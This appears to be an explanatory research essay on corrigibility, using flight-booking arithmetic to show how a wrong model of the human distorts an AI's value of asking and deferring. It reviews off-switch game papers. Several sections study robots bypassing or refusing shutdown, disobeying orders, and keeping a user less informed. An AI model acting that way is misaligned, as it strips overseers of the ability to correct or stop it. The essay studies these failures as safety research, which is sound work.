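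## How a wrong human model distorts the value of asking

A learner that can question a person also needs its human model to decide whether a question is worth asking. The *value of asking* is the expected payoff from acting after the answer, minus the expected payoff from acting immediately. The learner has to estimate this value before it receives the answer, so a wrong human model can lead it to trust worthless answers or skip helpful questions.

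### Apparent and actual value

Suppose the travel assistant can move the traveller to an earlier flight. The change is worth 1 to her if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and leaving the booking alone is worth 0. The assistant correctly puts the chance that the change is good at 60%, so making the change immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

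The assistant could first ask her whether she wants the earlier flight. Suppose it assumes that her answers are 90% reliable, whether the change is good or bad. Out of 100 such cases, it expects a "yes" in 54 where the change is good and 4 where it is bad. Making the change only after a "yes" is then worth (54 − 4) / 100 = 0.50, so the assistant values asking at 0.30, which is the *apparent value* of asking.

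The *actual value* is calculated with the assistant responding to each answer in the same way, but using the answers she really gives. If she answers at random, she says "yes" in 30 of the good cases and 20 of the bad ones. The assistant then gets 0.10 on average, 0.10 less than if it had never asked.

The opposite mistake makes the assistant skip a useful question. If it assumes that her answers are 55% reliable, then out of 100 cases it expects her to say "no" in 27 where the change is good and 22 where it is bad, so it would make the change even after a "no". Her answer wouldn't affect its decision, so it sees no value in asking and doesn't ask. If her answers are really 90% reliable, asking would have been worth 0.30.

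| Assumed reliability | Real reliability | Apparent value of asking | Actual value | Value with the correct human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 55% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

In this example, the apparent value is the assumed reliability minus 0.6, or zero if that is negative. The third row shows that underestimating her reliability does no harm as long as the assistant still asks and follows the answer. But if the question took time worth 0.15 to her, the assistant would wrongly decide not to ask.

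The apparent value of asking is never negative because the learner could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It plans to do something else only when it expects to gain. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists the theorem's assumptions, including that learning is free, that the learner maximises its expected payoff and that it is certain to update by Bayes' rule. A learner that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information because the answer might mislead it.

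A short proof in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) requires the learner's beliefs after the answer to average out to its belief before, which depends on the human model. Suppose the assistant starts out 60% confident that the change is good and assumes the user's answers are 90% reliable. Its confidence rises to 93% after a "yes" and falls to 14% after a "no". It expects a "yes" 58% of the time, so the average is 60%, matching its starting belief. If she actually answers at random, she says "yes" only 50% of the time, and the average falls to 54%. The theorem still holds for the results the assistant expects, but it no longer guarantees the actual results.

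### How far apart the two values can be

The gap between the apparent and actual values has a simple limit. It uses the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a yes-or-no answer, this is just the difference in the probability of a "yes". If the prior is correct, then:

gap between apparent and actual value ≤ range of payoffs × average total variation distance between assumed and real answer probabilities

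The range is the most that the learner's choice of action can change the payoff under any one reward. The average weights each possible reward by its prior probability.

The derivation of the limit holds fixed what the learner will do after each answer. The payoff from acting at once doesn't depend on the answers, so it cancels. That leaves, for each possible reward, an average payoff over the answers, calculated once with the assumed probabilities and once with the real ones. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one answer to another changes that average by at most 0.1 times the range of payoffs. Averaging over the possible rewards gives the limit.

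In the flight example, the range is 1, because the payoff is either 1 or 0 if the change is good and either −1 or 0 if it is bad. The distance between 90% reliable answers and random ones is 0.4, so the gap can be at most 0.4. The actual gap, from 0.30 to −0.10, is also 0.4.

The same limit applies to the value that a learner with the wrong model misses. A change in the answer probabilities shifts the payoff of every way of using the answers by at most this amount, so the best achievable payoff shifts by no more than that. When the assistant assumes 55% and the truth is 90%, the distance is 0.35 and the missed value is 0.30.

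The limit grows with the stakes. If the traveller's penalty for a bad change were 100 instead of 1, an error of one percentage point in the assumed reliability would shift the value of following her answers by about 0.4. The limit also grows with the number of questions, because small differences in single answers add up to large differences between sequences of answers. Over a long enough series, the distance approaches its maximum of 1 and the limit is too loose to be useful. This fits the earlier result that a learner with the wrong human model can become certain of the wrong reward as answers accumulate.

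An assistant that estimates a person's reliability from a few test questions tends to overestimate the value of asking her. Suppose the traveller answers at random, so her answers are worthless, and the assistant tests her on five questions whose correct answers it knows. She gets four or five right by luck 19% of the time, and the assistant then values asking at 0.20 or 0.40. When she gets three or fewer right, it values asking at 0. It never assigns a value below 0, so no underestimates offset the overestimates, and the average value it assigns is 0.04.

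*Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) proves a similar result for investors who use past data to estimate what a signal is worth. With eight assets, four signals and a year of daily data, an investor with a risk tolerance of $1 million overestimates the signals' value by an average of about $66,000 per decision.

### When to stop asking

After one "yes" that the assistant believes is 90% reliable, it is 93% sure that the change is good. A "no" to a second, equally reliable question would only cancel the "yes" and return its belief to 60%. It would still make the change, so it assigns no value to asking one more question. Two more questions would be worth about 0.05, because two "no" answers would outweigh the first "yes", but a learner that looks only one question ahead doesn't take this into account.

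If the traveller answered at random, the chance that the change is good is still 60%. Asking her husband, whose answers are 90% reliable, would then be worth 0.30. But the assistant wrongly trusts her "yes", so it values his answer at 0 and doesn't ask him.

Errors that several answers share have the same effect, even if the assistant is right about how reliable each answer is. Suppose the traveller's answers are 90% reliable, and the assistant treats her errors as independent when they actually come from misreading the flight's date. If she has misread it, she will give the same wrong answer however often the assistant rephrases the question.

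| After two "yes" answers | Errors treated as independent | Errors really shared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is good | 99.2% | 93.1% |
| Value of checking her calendar, which is 99% reliable | 0 | 0.06 |

The second "yes" adds no information, but the assistant gives it as much weight as the first. It becomes confident enough to make the change even if the calendar contradicts her, so it sees no reason to check the calendar.

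Before it asks anything, the assistant makes the opposite mistake and expects three answers from her to be worth 0.37, when together they are worth only 0.30, the same as her first answer alone. It therefore asks her too often and everyone else too rarely.

Her repeated answers could reveal the problem. If her errors were independent, two answers to the same question would disagree 18% of the time, but hers never do. However, a learner that allows only for independent errors would conclude from this agreement that she is perfectly reliable, and trust her even more. To avoid this, it has to allow for shared errors from the start or compare her answers with evidence from another source.

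### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the value of asking to whether a robot will let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan worth U to her, but only she knows U. It can carry out the plan at once, which bypasses the off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise her payoff, so its incentive to wait is:

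average of (chance that she allows the plan × U) − the larger of (average U) and 0

If the human never errs, she allows the plan exactly when it is good for her. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and removes every bad one, so the robot's incentive to wait is never negative. It is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. In the flight example, waiting for an infallible traveller is worth 0.60, compared with 0.20 for acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot uncertain about what people want has a reason to preserve its off switch.

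Their second result covers a person who makes Boltzmann-random mistakes. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it should wait if and only if:

σ² × average slope > |μ| × chance of a correction

The slope measures how quickly her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value to her. A correction is a decision by her that overrules the robot's own choice. The right-hand side is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. The left-hand side is what it gains because she is more likely to press the switch when the plan is bad.

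Suppose μ is 1 and the human's beta is 1. If σ is 1, the left side is 0.178 and the right side is 0.303, so the robot should act without waiting. If σ is 2, the left side is about 0.56 and the right side is about 0.35, so it should wait. A less certain robot has more to learn from her, even though she is no more reliable.

The robot's model of the human can therefore determine whether the off switch works. When σ is 1, a robot that assumes she is infallible expects to gain 0.08 by waiting, but it loses 0.125 if her beta is actually 1. If she is infallible and the robot assumes her beta is 1, it bypasses her and misses the 0.08 gain.

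Some people should not be able to switch a robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unaccompanied toddler whom a self-driving car is taking to preschool. For other cases, they recommend that designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. Extra uncertainty would make the robot defer more but also make it less useful, especially if it has many possible actions. They leave the effects of misspecified models to future work.

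### Asking and obeying

Neth points out that a learner that asks can ignore the answer, but a robot that defers in the off-switch game has to obey it. In the flight example, the value of obeying is the traveller's reliability minus 0.6, which can be negative. If the assistant thinks she is 55% reliable, it values asking at 0 and obeying at −0.05.

Neth shows that when a robot is already confident, a little doubt about the human's answer is enough to make asking worse than acting. In his example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

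Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior should sometimes ignore mistaken orders, but a robot with a strange prior could use the same reasoning to ignore good ones. Designers made the robot uncertain about the reward so that they would not have to specify it correctly, but now they have to specify the prior correctly, which may be just as hard.

Designers could also force the robot to assume that people never give misleading answers, so that it always defers. Neth objects that advanced systems need an accurate understanding of people for many tasks, so this robot might be too limited for anyone to use. Freedman and Gleave (2022) argue in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that the robot would also draw false conclusions about a person's values whenever she approved a harmful plan by mistake.

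A single reliability figure can also be too crude. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U and any pattern of human error. The robot needs only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how reliably the person judges good and bad plans. Waiting is better than acting at once if:

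chance of a bad plan × chance she stops it × average loss avoided > chance of a good plan × chance she stops it × average gain lost

(The formula printed in their main theorem uses the wrong error rate for bad plans, but the proof has the right one.)

Suppose a good flight change is still worth 1, but a bad one now costs 5. The assistant's best option without asking is to do nothing. A cautious traveller refuses 30% of the good changes and every bad one. An agreeable traveller accepts every good change and 45% of the bad ones. Both decide correctly 82% of the time, so an assistant that knew only their overall accuracy would treat them alike. But obeying the cautious traveller is worth 0.42, while obeying the agreeable one is worth −0.30.

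### Robots that learn from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a series of orders. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot can obey or choose another. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The robot estimates the weights from her orders so far and uses the estimate to judge whether the latest order is a mistake.

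A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. With a correct human model, the best robot that learns what she wants does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and exactly as well only if she never errs. Otherwise it eventually does better. The more often she errs, the more it can gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

Milli and colleagues give the robot a wrong value of beta. This can change the actions of a robot that combines the human's orders with a prior, because beta determines how much the orders count relative to the prior. It doesn't change the actions of a robot that relies only on the reward weights making the orders most probable, because a wrong beta changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Milli and colleagues suggest this may be why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fixes beta at 1, works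 well in practice.

This robustness doesn't always help in the flight example. An assistant that ignored its prior would obey a "no" whenever it assumed a reliability above 50%, so it would behave the same way under the right beta and the wrong one. If it assumed 55% and the truth was 90%, it would gain the 0.30 that the assistant with a prior forgoes. But if her answers really were 55% reliable, it would lose 0.05 by obeying them.

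Features missing from the robot's model are more dangerous. Suppose three flights cost 100, 200 and 300 dollars and take 10, 8 and 6 hours. The traveller orders the middle one because it lands nearer her home, but the robot's model includes only price and duration. No weights on those two features make the middle flight the best, because anyone who prefers it to one of the other flights must prefer the remaining one even more. The robot therefore treats her first order as a mistake.

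In simulations with ten features and ten actions per round, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward too many features rather than too few.

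"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a test for missing features. If no features are missing, a robot that infers the most probable weights from a single order should nearly always agree with that order. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, after each one, whether weights inferred from that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If it disagrees too often, it obeys every later order. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

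The test finds orders that no weights can explain, so it misses biases that look like preferences, such as the effect of the "last seats" banner. Milli and colleagues did not test such biases and say researchers need to study human models other than noisy rationality. Until then, they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

### An off switch that depends on nothing else

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch should work even when the designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1, and a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability; the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the program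 makes the robot calculate the bad outcome as 54 instead of −50.

A robot with this error always picks the risky plan, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. It loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No strategy for giving orders can make up for this, because the other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Whatever the person's order reveals about the risky plan, the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better than shutting down. It therefore calculates that listening to her has zero value, but in the worst case obeying her would have saved 50.

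Carey then considers several repairs:

- The designers program the robot to shut down whenever it is told to. The person can then order the safe plan and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it does so.
- They give the robot a large reward for shutting down. A robot without the error then shuts down too, and the average payoff is zero.
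- They compensate the robot for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

Carey also criticises Milli and colleagues' proposal that a robot should test its model before acting on its own. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as a single action. Each time the person takes the good one, the robot predicts her action correctly, so its model passes the test. When the robot starts to choose for itself, it takes the bad one every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

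Carey's remedy is a small, separate module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The module should be simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, and the robot should have no reason to remove or bypass it and a small reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one. The failed repairs show how hard it is to get the robot's incentives right.

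The error in Carey's example is in the reward function, not the human model, though Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar failures. A comment under Freedman and Gleave's essay describes a failure that does involve the human model. A robot is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the robot concludes that a bias stops them from admitting to plain tastes, and serves vanilla.

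The same comment replies to Carey that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that a robot that asked for approval before every minor action would be a poor assistant. This reply is fair for minor actions but weaker for an off switch, which people need most when something else in the system has gone wrong.

### Later extensions

Freedman and Gleave examine three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the person never errs and that her feedback is free. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has one action worth −1 and another worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the person tries to switch it off. A robot that can refuse to be switched off will stay on, because it can propose the other action in the next round. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this, since she can reject a proposal without ending the game.

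Long games also make human error more likely, because people find it harder to judge a long conditional plan than a single action. The robot could ask only about small steps, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the task, and each one takes the person's time. In the flight example, a question with a 0.05 penalty for the traveller is worth asking only if her answers are more than 65% reliable. When questions carry a penalty, even a small error in the human model can change whether the robot asks.

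*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may have good reason not to wait for a person who never errs, if each knows something the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has a program that would delete some files. The user knows her operating system's version, and the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

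| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code it has, so she allows the program only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The best solution is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

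Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user or the assistant more information never lowers the payoff if both play optimally, although it can make the assistant ask less often. But if the user doesn't consider what the assistant's question reveals, giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant might do better by keeping her less informed. They cite experiments suggesting that people often reason this way, so an assistant that expects optimal play may overestimate the value of informing them.

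Watching someone who makes no mistakes can also leave a robot uncertain. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to need to arrive before noon or just at some point today. If she needs to arrive before noon, she has to take the morning flight. If she can arrive any time today, the morning and evening flights suit her equally well, and she picks one at random. When she picks the morning flight, the chance that she needs to arrive before noon rises only from 50% to 67%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the robot's confidence is limited in this way whenever every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another possible goal. A robot that took her choice as proof that she needs to arrive before noon would assign no value to asking why she made it.

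Another response to misspecification, raised in the discussion of Freedman and Gleave's essay, is for the assistant to consider several human models at once. Suppose it thinks the traveller's answers are equally likely to be 90% reliable or random. After two "yes" answers, it is 86% sure that the flight change is good, compared with 99.2% if it had assumed 90% reliability. It values the calendar check at 0.13 instead of 0, so it keeps looking for evidence.

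This helps only if one of the models is close to the truth. A traveller who says "yes" to everything fits neither model, so after ten "yes" answers to rephrased versions of the question, the assistant would be 99.8% sure that the change is good and would again see no point in checking her calendar.
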